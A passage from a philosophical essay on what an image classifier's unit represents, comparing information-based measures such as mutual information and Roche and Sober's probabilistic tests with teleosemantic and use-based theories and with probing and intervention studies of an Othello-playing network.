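In the second collection, mutual information is highest for "dog or fox". The network still responds to each kind of animal exactly as before, and only the mix of images has changed. If the highest mutual information fixed the unit's content, we could change that content by adding photographs of foxes to the collection.

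Eliasmith's phrase about all stimulus conditions means that we can't leave any out, but it doesn't specify how often each one should count. We could count every possible array of pixels once, but nearly all of these look like random noise, and images of dogs would be too rare to affect the result.

More precise candidates bring back the disjunction problem even in the original collection. "Dog, or fox in dim light" has 0.54 bits of mutual information with the unit's firing, compared with 0.43 for "dog". The property of being one of the images that make the unit fire has 0.77 bits, the highest possible value. This property is the long disjunction again, and if it is the content, the unit is never wrong. Mutual information can pick out "dog" only if something else has already excluded these candidates.

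### Restricting the candidates

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, accepts that the candidate contents must be restricted. He argues that neuroscientists who study low-level perception implicitly rely on a theory of content that he calls maxMI. On this theory, a state represents the item in a certain set with which it has the most mutual information.

In his simplified example, a neuron helps people to recognise faces, and it might represent the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth. Each candidate is a quantity with a range of values. Researchers would measure how often each value occurs and how often the neuron fires for it, then calculate which quantity has the most mutual information with the neuron's activity.

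Three constraints keep the set of candidates small. We may distinguish only those values of the internal state that later parts of the system can use, and only those values of the external item that the senses can discriminate. The candidates must also be relevant to the function of the part of the system that contains the state. A part's function, in Cummins's sense, is what it contributes to a capacity of the whole system, such as recognising faces, and doesn't depend on evolutionary history.

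The constraint on functions would exclude many of the strange candidates for the example unit. If the classifier's capacity is to sort animals by species, "dog" and "fox" are relevant and "one of these 224 images" presumably isn't. The function then excludes that long disjunction before anyone calculates the mutual information. Heemskerk would not regard this as an objection, since he holds that information and function fix content together. But his theory therefore can't support the claim that the strongest statistical dependence is enough to pick out one content.

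Restricting the candidate contents also doesn't settle which mix of images we should use to measure the dependence. A network that sorts animals can still be given a folder full of fox pictures. The function would have to determine which circumstances count as well as which contents do.

### Why purely probabilistic theories fail

Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines what purely probabilistic causal theories could achieve. Such a theory assigns a content to a state using only a list of the state's possible causes and the probabilities that relate them to the state. To solve the disjunction problem, the theory must be able to pick "dog" over "fox" and "dog or fox". To solve the distality problem, it must also be able to pick "dog" over earlier and later links in the causal chain, such as the image on the retina. Roche and Sober call the task of solving both problems "the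 hard problem".

The tests are deliberately easy. A theory passes if it gives the right content for at least one possible set of probabilities, even if nothing in the real world has those probabilities. Passing is therefore only a small success, but a theory that fails cannot give the right content in any case of the kind tested.

They begin with eight basic theories. Two of these are equivalent, because if dogs make the state more probable, the state also makes dogs more probable. In the table, R stands for the occurrence of the state and X for a possible content. The last column, which is not from their paper, applies each theory to the example unit, with "dog", "fox" and "dog or fox" as the candidates.

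| R represents X if and only if | Passes the disjunction test | Passes the distality test | Content of the example unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X given R) = 1 | No | No | None of the three |
| P(R given X) = 1 | Yes | No | None of the three |
| R and X raise each other's probability (two equivalent theories) | Yes | No | All three |
| P(X given R) is higher than for any rival | No | Yes | "Dog or fox" |
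| P(R given X) is higher than for any rival | Yes | No | "Dog" |
| R raises the probability of X by more than that of any rival | Yes | No | "Dog or fox" |
| X raises the probability of R by more than any rival does | Yes | No | "Dog" |

No basic theory passes both tests. Roche and Sober also combine two or more of the conditions, joining them either all with "and" or all with "or". Seven distinct conditions give 120 combinations of each sort, for a total of 240 hybrids, and none of these solves the hard problem either.

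The main idea of the proof is that the last link in a chain usually predicts the effect better than the earlier links do. Suppose a dog acts on the unit only through a pattern in an earlier layer. Once we know whether the pattern is present, learning whether there is a dog tells us nothing more about whether the unit will fire. Philosophers say that the pattern screens off the dog. The probability of firing given a dog is then a weighted average:

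P(fires given dog) = P(pattern given dog) × P(fires given pattern) + P(no pattern given dog) × P(fires given no pattern).

If 90 per cent of dogs produce the pattern, and the unit fires 95 per cent of the time with the pattern and 5 per cent without it, then the unit's firing rate for dogs is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. This is lower than its rate of 0.95 for the pattern. The two rates would be equal only if every dog produced the pattern. So a theory that selects the cause with the highest firing rate selects the pattern over the dog.

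A theory that selects the most probable cause given the state can avoid this result. In an example by Roche and Sober, the state sometimes occurs without its usual nearby cause, and the distant object is common. Given the state, the object has a probability of 0.68 and the nearby cause 0.63. But this theory fails the disjunction test, since "dog or fox" is always at least as probable as "dog".

Hybrids have the same faults. If we join conditions with "and", "dog" has to satisfy all of them, and every combination includes one that it can't satisfy in one of the two tests. If we join them with "or", an unwanted candidate becomes part of the answer by satisfying just one.

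### Three ways out

Roche and Sober consider three responses, including weakening the theories so that they state only a sufficient condition for content or only a necessary one. A sufficient condition can't exclude anything, because a candidate that doesn't meet it may still be the content for another reason. A necessary condition can exclude candidates, but the weakened theories pass and fail exactly the same tests as the originals.

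Another response is to replace probabilities with correlation or mutual information. The standard correlation coefficient passes the disjunction test. For the example unit, it is 0.81 for "dog" and 0.75 for "dog or fox". But it fails the distality test, as does a theory that first chooses the set of alternatives, such as "dog" and "no dog", with the highest mutual information and then chooses one of them. The data processing inequality theorem explains why. If a dog affects a state only through some intermediate cause, the state can't have more mutual information with the dog than with that cause. In the classifier, the pixels determine whether the unit fires, so the unit has the full 0.77 bits of mutual information with the pixels, but it has only 0.43 bits with the presence of a dog.

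They consider it promising to look for less familiar measures, and they found one that passes both tests: P(X given R)² − P(X)². They don't believe it is the right theory, and ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of cubing them. The measure also fails a stricter disjunction test, in which the unwanted cause makes the state more probable. The example unit meets this condition, since it fires for 30 per cent of foxes but only 22 per cent of all images. The measure is higher for "dog or fox" (0.79) than for "dog" (0.61).

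The stricter test also explains a surprising result in the table. The theory that compares how much the state raises each probability passes the easier test only if the unwanted cause is so common that the state makes it less probable. If both causes raise the probability of the state, the disjunction's increase is the sum of the two separate increases, so it is always larger than either one. Ordinary look-alikes, such as foxes, raise the probability of the state, so the stricter test seems more relevant. Roche and Sober conclude that philosophers should continue to study probabilistic theories, which is reasonable because many measures are still untried. But they have so far found no measure that solves both problems for an ordinary look-alike.

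### Bees, droneflies and spare detectors

Artiga and Sebastián had already raised the distality problem for the theories of Eliasmith, Usher and Rupert. Their example, which Roche and Sober quote, is activity in a brain area that responds to faces. This activity will normally depend more strongly on earlier activity elsewhere in the brain than on faces, so the theories imply that it represents the earlier activity. Eliasmith tried to exclude such internal causes by ruling out anything that the system's computational description relates to the state. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this rule wrongly excludes some contents, since some brain states do represent other brain states, and that it fails to exclude photons.

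They also argue that these theories allow too few errors. The dronefly is a harmless insect that resembles the honeybee, and predators that avoid bees tend to avoid it too. A state that leads a predator to avoid both insects seems to represent bees, because only bees explain why avoidance is useful. But droneflies may trigger the state as often as bees do, or more often if bees evolve to look less typical. In either case, the state doesn't fire at a higher rate for bees than for droneflies, so these theories imply that it can't represent bees.

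One could answer that the state represents anything that looks like a bee. That seems plausible for a simple predator, but less so for people, who can think about bees as such even if they usually mistake droneflies for them.

Artiga and Sebastián object that, on such theories, one could change the content of an animal's state by killing some bees. The objection doesn't quite apply to Rupert's theory, because the proportion of bees that trigger the state can stay the same when bees become rarer. It does apply to mutual information, as the example of the folder with fewer dogs and more foxes shows.

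Usher's second condition is a problem when several states represent the same thing. Artiga and Sebastián note that vision and hearing may both represent the path of a moving object. Under Usher's condition, if one of these states is even slightly better evidence of the path, the other doesn't represent it. Neural networks often contain such duplicates. In one network, 37 units matched aeroplanes, but at most one of them could represent aeroplanes under Usher's theory.

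The opposite difficulty arises when one state has several contents. Different mixtures of light can produce the same response in the eye, and Artiga and Sebastián think the resulting state represents any of these mixtures. A theory that selects a single best cause must choose one if their probabilities differ even slightly. Rupert allows a term to refer to two kinds if both trigger it at roughly equal rates, well above those of other kinds. This would suit the polysemantic unit that responds to lipsticks and wild boars. But if a predator's state responds equally often to two kinds of insect, that state would also be ambiguous, when the predator may simply be wrong half the time.

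Their last objection is that statistical dependence doesn't explain why anything represents at all, since almost every event carries information about its causes. They think a theory of content needs functions as well as statistical dependence, or perhaps instead of it. This objection doesn't refute someone who only wants to know which content a representation has. But the problems with error and duplicates would remain even if we already knew which states were representations.

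### How researchers score units and probes

Researchers who label units often use a best-match rule of their own. Network dissection, for example, gives a unit the label with the highest ratio of overlap to total area.

We can apply the same formula to whole images. In the original collection, 180 images both show a dog and make the example unit fire, and 244 do at least one of these, so "dog" scores 180/244, or 0.74. "Dog or fox" scores 0.67. In the collection with 50 dogs and 250 foxes, "dog" scores 0.32 and "dog or fox" scores 0.38, so the label changes, as it did with mutual information. Network dissection avoids the most unusual disjunctions only because people write the list of labels.

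A related difficulty is that a probe's accuracy means little until we compare it with the accuracy someone could achieve without looking at the activations. A very simple probe that answers "dog" whenever the example unit fires classifies 936 of the 1,000 images in the original collection correctly, and 906 in the second. But only 50 images in the second collection show dogs, so a program that always answered "no dog" would classify 950 of them correctly.

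A powerful probe may also succeed by memorising its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. In a study of grammar, researchers might give each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" always receives label 7 and "run" label 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The researchers then subtract its accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one. If a probe scored 95 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on the arbitrary labels, the difference would be only 5 points, and much of its success might come from its own capacity to memorise.

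A control task can't determine whether a unit represents "dog" or "dog or fox", because neither is an arbitrary labelling, and a probe might beat its control task by a wide margin for both. Such a result does show that the activations contain evidence about the property in a form that this kind of probe can use. This is useful because later layers may be able to use the evidence too, and a probe at chance level would count against the proposed content. But by the data processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about dogs than the pixels do. If we explained a late layer's content by the amount of information it contains, we would have at least as good a reason to assign that content to the pixels. A good probe result in a late layer shows how easy the information is to extract there.

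### Do larger networks come to represent the same things?

Researchers also use statistical dependence to compare whole networks. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if they differ in their training and the kind of data they use. The evidence consists of similarity scores. Researchers give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether photographs that lie close together in the first model have captions that lie close together in the second.

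Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size can inflate such scores even if two models have nothing in common. One cause is the width of a layer, meaning the number of activations it contains. For some scores, those that compare the overall arrangement of all the items, the score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a good match by chance.

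Layer width distorts scores based on neighbours much less. Suppose we find the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,001 items in both models and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, however wide the layers are.

To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the pairs, so that each photograph goes with the wrong caption, and recalculate the score each time. They set a threshold near the top of these chance scores and rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. When they report the best match over all layers, they also search all layers for the best match in the shuffled pairs.

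After this correction, the convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappeared. The models still overlapped significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove the trend, because the chance level of a best match across layers depends on properties of each model by itself. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement is still an open question.

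Shi and colleagues also partly explain why another study found that the overlap between neighbours collapsed on larger collections. If we keep the number of neighbours at ten and add more photographs, the ten nearest become more alike, so a high overlap requires agreement about finer differences. As with the example unit, the result depends partly on the collection researchers choose.

Even an undisputed match between two networks' representations would not settle what they represent. Landau and Keren distinguish a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models come to share a statistical model of their data, from a stronger one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. They argue that the evidence so far is compatible with a still weaker claim, that models trained on large collections develop similar useful structures. Suppose that two networks both place photographs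 of dim foxes among photographs of dogs. Every photograph has the same neighbours in both networks, and shuffling the pairs would confirm that this agreement isn't due to chance. But both networks may be misrepresenting the foxes as dogs, or both may be correctly representing dogs and foxes as a single group.

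## Does the function or use of a state settle its content?

We can say that both networks misrepresent the dim foxes only if there is a standard that their states can fail to meet. Functions supply such standards. The function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function. Similarly, if the function of the example unit is to track dogs, it fails to perform that function when it fires for a fox, however often foxes make it fire.

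Teleosemantic theories derive content from functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most defenders of these theories take an item's function to be whatever earlier items of that type did that led natural selection, or a similar process, to preserve the type. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have them. This definition of function contains no semantic terms. It also replaces optimal conditions with the past conditions in which a state, or the system that uses it, succeeded.

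### Which part of the history counts?

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske replaced the learning period with functions that internal states acquire through learning. Suppose a rat has a state that indicates a tone, and pressing a lever brings food only while the tone sounds. Because the state indicates the tone, conditioning makes it cause the rat to press the lever. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the tone, and it misrepresents if a siren later triggers it. Dretske's earlier theory based the state's content on whatever it indicated while the rat was learning, whereas this one uses only the indication that explains why the state now causes the pressing.

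Dretske noticed in 1986 that such functions can be hard to determine. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them draws them up to their deaths. In that case the bacteria's magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske answered that only a creature able to learn new ways to detect the same distant thing can represent it determinately, but philosophers disagree about whether such learning helps.

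Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a state, which she calls its consumers. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger at that time and place, so the slap means "danger here, now". The slap had to coincide with danger often enough for the habit of diving to help beavers survive, but it did not have to guarantee danger. For Millikan, content is fixed by the conditions on those past occasions when the consumers succeeded in the way that explains why they survived.

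Philosophers often test such theories on a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. This behavior fed the frog's ancestors only when the tongue caught food, so on Millikan's theory the state that triggers it means "frog food". The theory also offers an answer to the distality problem, because the state represents the food rather than the light reflected from it if its content depends on what fed the frog's ancestors.

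Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a new state in response to red. The kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and this keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it helped kimu avoid snorf, so Millikan's theory gives the state the content "no snorf here". But a kimu would willingly approach a crowd of snorf if there were a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the result and argues that a state need not represent its cause. For example, a tortoise can recognise food even though it cannot see that the food is nutritious.

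Karen Neander bases a state's content on the system that produces it. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, and has never been able to detect nutritional value. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had, so on her view the frog's state means "something small, dark and moving", and the kimu's means "red". A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore makes no visual mistake. Errors are still possible, for example when a frog with damage to part of its brain tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

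A theory like Millikan's counts the example unit's response to a fox as an error, because the later layers that use the unit contributed to correct labels when the image showed a dog. A theory like Neander's probably counts the same response as correct, because the earlier layers respond to features that dogs and foxes share.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) avoids a strict division between producers and consumers. This suits networks, where nearly every layer is both. Shea looks for outcomes that a system produces across a range of inputs and circumstances. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must also have stabilised these outcomes. He then asks which relations between internal states and the world explain how the system achieved them. If the unit's correlation with dogs explains the classifier's stable success, the unit represents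 dogs.

### Does gradient descent select anything?

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that gradient descent is selection in the sense that teleosemantics needs, because it keeps weights that reduce the loss much as evolution keeps traits that improve fitness. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training moves the weights in a direction chosen to reduce the loss, but they don't think this matters, since both processes create a difference between normal and abnormal performance.

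That seems right, given that Dretske allowed conditioning to confer functions and conditioning isn't random either. A bigger difference is that evolution selects among rival organisms, whereas ordinary training changes a single network. But some philosophers, such as Justin Garson, count a process as selection if it retains some items rather than others, even when nothing reproduces.

If training does select, we can propose that a state represents what training optimised it to track, however imperfectly it does so. Researchers would then have to study the pressures that shaped a state as well as the inputs that activate it now. A small calculation shows how this could help with the foxes. Suppose the classifier has an output for dogs that gives a probability p, and the example unit affects it through a single weight. In the standard method, each image changes that weight by

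η(y − p)a,

where η is a small number, y is 1 if the label is "dog" and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it doesn't. Early in training, p may simply equal the share of dogs in the collection, which is 0.2. The 180 dogs that make the unit fire then raise the weight by 180 × 0.8η = 144η. The 30 foxes and 14 other images lower it by 44 × 0.2η = 8.8η. The weight therefore grows because of the dogs and in spite of the foxes.

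In the collection with 50 dogs and 250 foxes, p would start at 0.05. The dogs would raise the weight by 42.75η, and everything else would lower it by 4.45η. Mutual information favoured "dog or fox" in that collection, but dogs still explain why the unit supports the label "dog". The history of selection therefore separates dogs from foxes where covariation could not. This result depends on the labels, because the foxes would have helped to raise the weight if the label had been "canine".

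One doubt about this proposal is that training adjusts each weight only to lower the loss of the whole network, which doesn't require each unit to have a well-defined function. Suppose that one unit fires for dogs and boars, another fires for boars only, and the network subtracts the second from the first to get its score for dogs. The score is correctly 1 for a dog and 0 for a boar, so training doesn't push the first unit to stop firing for boars. We then can't tell from the training history whether the first unit's response to a boar is an error that the second unit corrects or a proper part of the computation.

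The calculation also relied on foxes having appeared in training. If none did, "dog" and "dog or dim fox" explain the growth of the weight equally well. One could instead call the response to a fox an error if later training would weaken it. But training usually ends before people use a network, so the correction would be hypothetical, and somebody would have to decide which labels the hypothetical training used.

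### Errors as bad predictions

A rival view says that a state is mistaken when it leads to bad predictions, whatever the state's history. Suppose somebody sees a cow in the dark and has the state she usually has for horses. If she confidently expects to see a horse when she turns on a torch, she is wrong, and anyone can check this. If she thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, her state may mean "horse or cow in the dark".

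This idea applies easily to networks that make predictions. Some image generators, for example, learn to remove noise from pictures. If such a network receives a noisy picture of a cow and fills in a horse's head, we can measure the error by comparing pixels, without saying what any state means. We could also test the same state in a picture with less noise, to see whether the network still fills in a horse's head. The idea is harder to apply to an image classifier, which predicts only labels.

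Locating the error inside the network is harder. A bad prediction usually depends on many states, and any of them could be the source of the error. If the state meant "horse or cow" and a later layer wrongly ruled out cows, the generator would draw the same horse's head. Predictions therefore help to show that something has gone wrong, but we have to know how later layers use the state before we can attribute the error to it.

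### A duplicate without a history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of him. On a historical theory, the copy's states have no functions and so no content, although Davidson's friends wouldn't notice any difference. Landau and Keren argue that the case isolates a central question for artificial systems, which is whether content requires the right origin.

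The equivalent for networks would be a program that fills in weights at random and happens to reproduce a trained classifier exactly. With only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, so nobody will ever encounter such a classifier. A copied file of weights is a different case. The copy exists because the original worked, so it could plausibly inherit the original's functions.

Defenders of historical theories give different answers. Millikan and Neander say our intuition about the swamp creature is wrong, just as it was wrong to think there could be water without H₂O. David Papineau says his theory describes what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature doesn't refute it. Shea accepts that the creature has no settled content when it appears, but thinks it would gain some as it interacts with the world and feedback stabilises its successes. A random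 duplicate with fixed weights couldn't learn from feedback. But Shea also counts contributions to a system's own persistence as a source of functions, so on his theory the duplicate might still acquire functions if people kept it running because it sorted photographs well.

Discounting the duplicate therefore has little practical effect. But the case shows that a historical theory can assign content to only one of two networks that respond identically to every input and every experiment, so tests on a finished network can't reveal this difference.

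### How interventions test use

Experiments can reveal how a network uses a state now. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) connects the two usual methods of interpretation with two kinds of principle about content. Information principles concern what causes a state, which researchers study with probes. Use principles concern what the state causes, which researchers test by changing an activation and observing the output. If amplifying a direction makes a language model produce text about cats, that is some evidence that the direction represents cats.

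Interventions matter because a probe can compute information that the network itself doesn't. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a network that reads the moves of a board game. Its activations might only preserve the list of moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules and compute the position. To check, researchers change the activations in the way the probe associates with a different position. If the network then suggests moves suited to the new position, its later layers use the information the probe decoded. Researchers could run a similar test for grammar by changing the state for "these" in "I ate these" from plural to singular and seeing whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples".

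Jacqueline Harding combined both kinds of test in a set of conditions for research on language. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports her three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must in principle be able to misrepresent the property.

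Other writers doubt that the last condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* omits it from its own criteria because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its purposes, and Chalmers regards it as a test that a theory of content should pass, not as something that helps to fix content. Chalmers's description fits the example unit best. The requirement that the unit be capable of error rules out the long disjunction of everything that makes it fire, but leaves both "dog" and "furry animal with a muzzle", since a rug could trigger the unit in error on either reading.

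Chalmers also reports that few people expect information or use alone to yield a complete theory. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use does better with abstract concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate. In one of his examples, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, as expected if the edit had changed what the model represented about the tower. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Its outputs fit neither a full belief about the tower's location nor a mere association between two words.

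### A network that predicts Othello moves

The best-studied case involving both information and use is a network trained on Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network with eight layers on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move from sequences of squares, such as F5 and D6, without being given the rules or any description of the board.

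After training, the network's top suggested move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. It hadn't simply memorised games. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a network trained on the remaining games still suggested an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong for more than 20 per cent of squares in every layer. Non-linear probes, which contain a small network of their own, were wrong for 1.7 per cent in the best layer. On an untrained network, even non-linear probes were wrong for about 25 per cent, so training had added information about the board to the network.

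In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Highest accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
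| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Once we know whose turn it is, the two sets of labels carry the same information. If black is to move, "mine" means black, and if white is to move, it means white. A short argument shows why a linear probe can nevertheless find one and miss the other. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose a layer encodes m and t along separate directions, so that a linear probe can compute only um + vt + c. For the probe to identify black discs, this sum must be positive in both cases where m and t are equal:

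u + v + c > 0 and −u − v + c > 0.

Adding these gives c > 0. The sum must also be negative in both cases where m and t differ:

u − v + c < 0 and −u + v + c < 0.

Adding these gives c < 0, so no linear probe can do it. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by comparing m with t.

### Do the interventions choose between the labels?

Both groups tested whether the network used these states. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their non-linear probe classified one square as a different colour. They had to repeat the change in successive layers, because later layers otherwise used earlier activations that still matched the original board. Nanda and colleagues instead added a direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer.

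They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without any intervention, the network made an average of 2.72 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The non-linear method reduced this average to 0.12 and the linear method to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead of flipping it, adding the direction for "empty" reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. The method of Li and colleagues worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. A network in such a state appears to meet Harding's condition that misrepresentation be possible.

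Smaller networks show that information can be present without being used. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probes on the first layer worked about equally well in networks with one, four and eight layers. However, changing the board state changed the moves appropriately in the four-layer network but not in the one-layer network, a difference that the probe results alone wouldn't have revealed.

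Later studies have broadly supported the original finding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from this work that deeper networks fully develop and use the board state in their middle layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the study with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence that they learn the board's layout. Vafa and colleagues (2024), whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite, were more cautious, finding that models can do well on existing tests even when their internal models vary in coherence.

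The Othello network doesn't rely on the board state alone, either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough once few squares are empty. But interventions on the board state still worked in late positions, leaving an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board state and simpler cues.

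The success of the interventions doesn't by itself favour "mine" over "black". On black's turn, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black, and both methods produced the right moves. To separate the descriptions, we have to compare the effect of the same change on both players' turns. Adding the direction for "mine" should make the network treat a disc as black on black's turn and as white on white's turn, while adding a direction for "black" should make it treat the disc as black on either turn. The low average error over 1,000 test positions suggests that the effect does depend on whose turn it is, assuming that the positions included both players' turns.

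Other details also support the content "mine". Some parts of the first layer draw only on the current player's earlier moves, and others only on the opponent's. The rule for legal moves is also the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", so a network that encodes the board this way needs to learn it only once. The network's use of the direction that the linear probe found is therefore a good reason to assign that direction the content "mine".

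It doesn't show that the network fails to represent colour. The whole pattern of activations in a layer carries information about both colour and ownership, and later layers could in principle combine ownership with the turn to recover colour. If we take the whole pattern as the vehicle, the non-linear probe and its interventions support "black" almost as well. We can use the experiments to choose between the descriptions only after we have chosen a vehicle. Even then, "mine" is loose because the network isn't playing, and "the same colour as the next disc" describes the same squares more accurately.

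### The frog and the loss function

Philosophers disagree about what the frog represents. Millikan proposes "frog food", Neander proposes "something small, dark and moving", and Nicholas Agar combines the two. Manolo Martínez proposes "fly", the natural kind that explains why the other properties go together. Fodor argued that if all and only the small, dark, moving things around a frog were flies, selection for catching one would equally be selection for catching the other. Daniel Dennett thinks we can accept this indeterminacy, and others compare it to ordinary vagueness. Indeterminacy is easier to accept for a frog than for a person, who can wonder whether a small, dark, moving thing is a fly.

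Networks face the same problem in a form we can write down. In ordinary supervised training, the loss depends only on the inputs, the weights and the labels:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output for the i-th input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures the error. When cows and pastures always appear together in training, nothing in this formula separates a state that helped by tracking one from a state that helped by tracking the other. As with the frog, we can try to separate them by asking what the state was sensitive to, or what made the behaviour useful. The answers may differ, and the loss doesn't tell us which question fixes the content.

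Sometimes the loss does favour one description, but the wrong one. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine SmartCredit, a network that gives an applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Engineers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given to past applicants. The bank says that 550 represents how creditworthy Lucie is. But if the assessors had been unfairly harsh on some group of applicants, the network would have achieved a lower loss by being equally harsh than by scoring those applicants according to their actual creditworthiness. If success in training fixes content, 550 represents the score an assessor would have given Lucie, and it can be correct even if she would have repaid everything she borrowed.

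## Does a state represent the input data or the things behind them?

SmartCredit's training rewarded it for matching the assessors' scores, a nearer link in the causal chain than the applicants' creditworthiness. Because a network receives only data, training could favour a nearer link for almost any of its states. The distality problem is to explain how a state can still represent something farther back in the chain.

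The causal chain from a dog to the example unit passes through light, pixels and earlier layers, which raises the problem of which of these the unit represents. Roche and Sober trace this problem back at least to David Armstrong's work in 1968 and Dretske's 1981 book. They distinguish it from the easier problem of solipsism, which is how an organism can have beliefs about anything outside its own mind. A theory might solve the easier problem and still imply that beliefs are only about the retina. Similarly, a theory of networks might rule out earlier activations as what the unit represents and still imply that it represents pixels rather than dogs.

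### Why the nearer links fit better

A dog can affect the unit only through the links between them, and each link can fail, which is why the unit fired at a higher rate for a pattern in an earlier layer than for dogs. Even if good light made every dog produce the pattern, the two rates would only be equal, so good viewing conditions can narrow the gap but can't give dogs the higher rate.

The pixels match the unit's firing even more closely, because they determine whether it fires. Let S be the set of all pixel arrays that make the unit fire. The unit fires exactly when its input is in S, so nothing outside the network can match its firing more closely than membership in S does.

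### Many images of one dog

Dretske's answer in 1981 relied on perceptual constancy. As we walk around a dog, the image on the retina changes but we still see the same dog. Our perception therefore carries information about the dog but not about which image is on the retina.

The example unit has some constancy of this kind. Suppose that no two of the 1,000 test images have the same pixels. When the unit fires, the probability that the input was any particular one of the 224 arrays that activate it is 1/224, or about 0.004, whereas the probability of a dog is 0.80. A dog is therefore much more probable than any single array, but less probable than S, which has a probability of 1.

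Fodor argued in 1990 that the nearer causes of a thought form an open-ended list, and that such a list can't appear in a law. This is plausible for people, who keep finding new ways to detect dogs, such as hearing a bark or reading a sign on a gate. But the list is closed for a classifier whose weights no longer change, because there are finitely many possible images and the weights determine which of them belong to S, even though nobody could write them all down.

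A better reason to reject S is that its members may have nothing in common except that they make the unit fire. If S were the content, the unit would also almost never be wrong, as with the long disjunction of its causes. But other pixel-level contents do allow error. If the unit represented "an image with the usual look of a dog", it would be mistaken when it fired for a rug. Constancy gives us a reason to look beyond single images, but it doesn't establish that the unit represents the animal.

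### Who wrote the labels?

Functions offer a way to argue that a state represents objects rather than pixels. Neander bases a state's content on the systems that produce it. She argues that a visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round, since the frog's ancestors gained nothing from the light itself.

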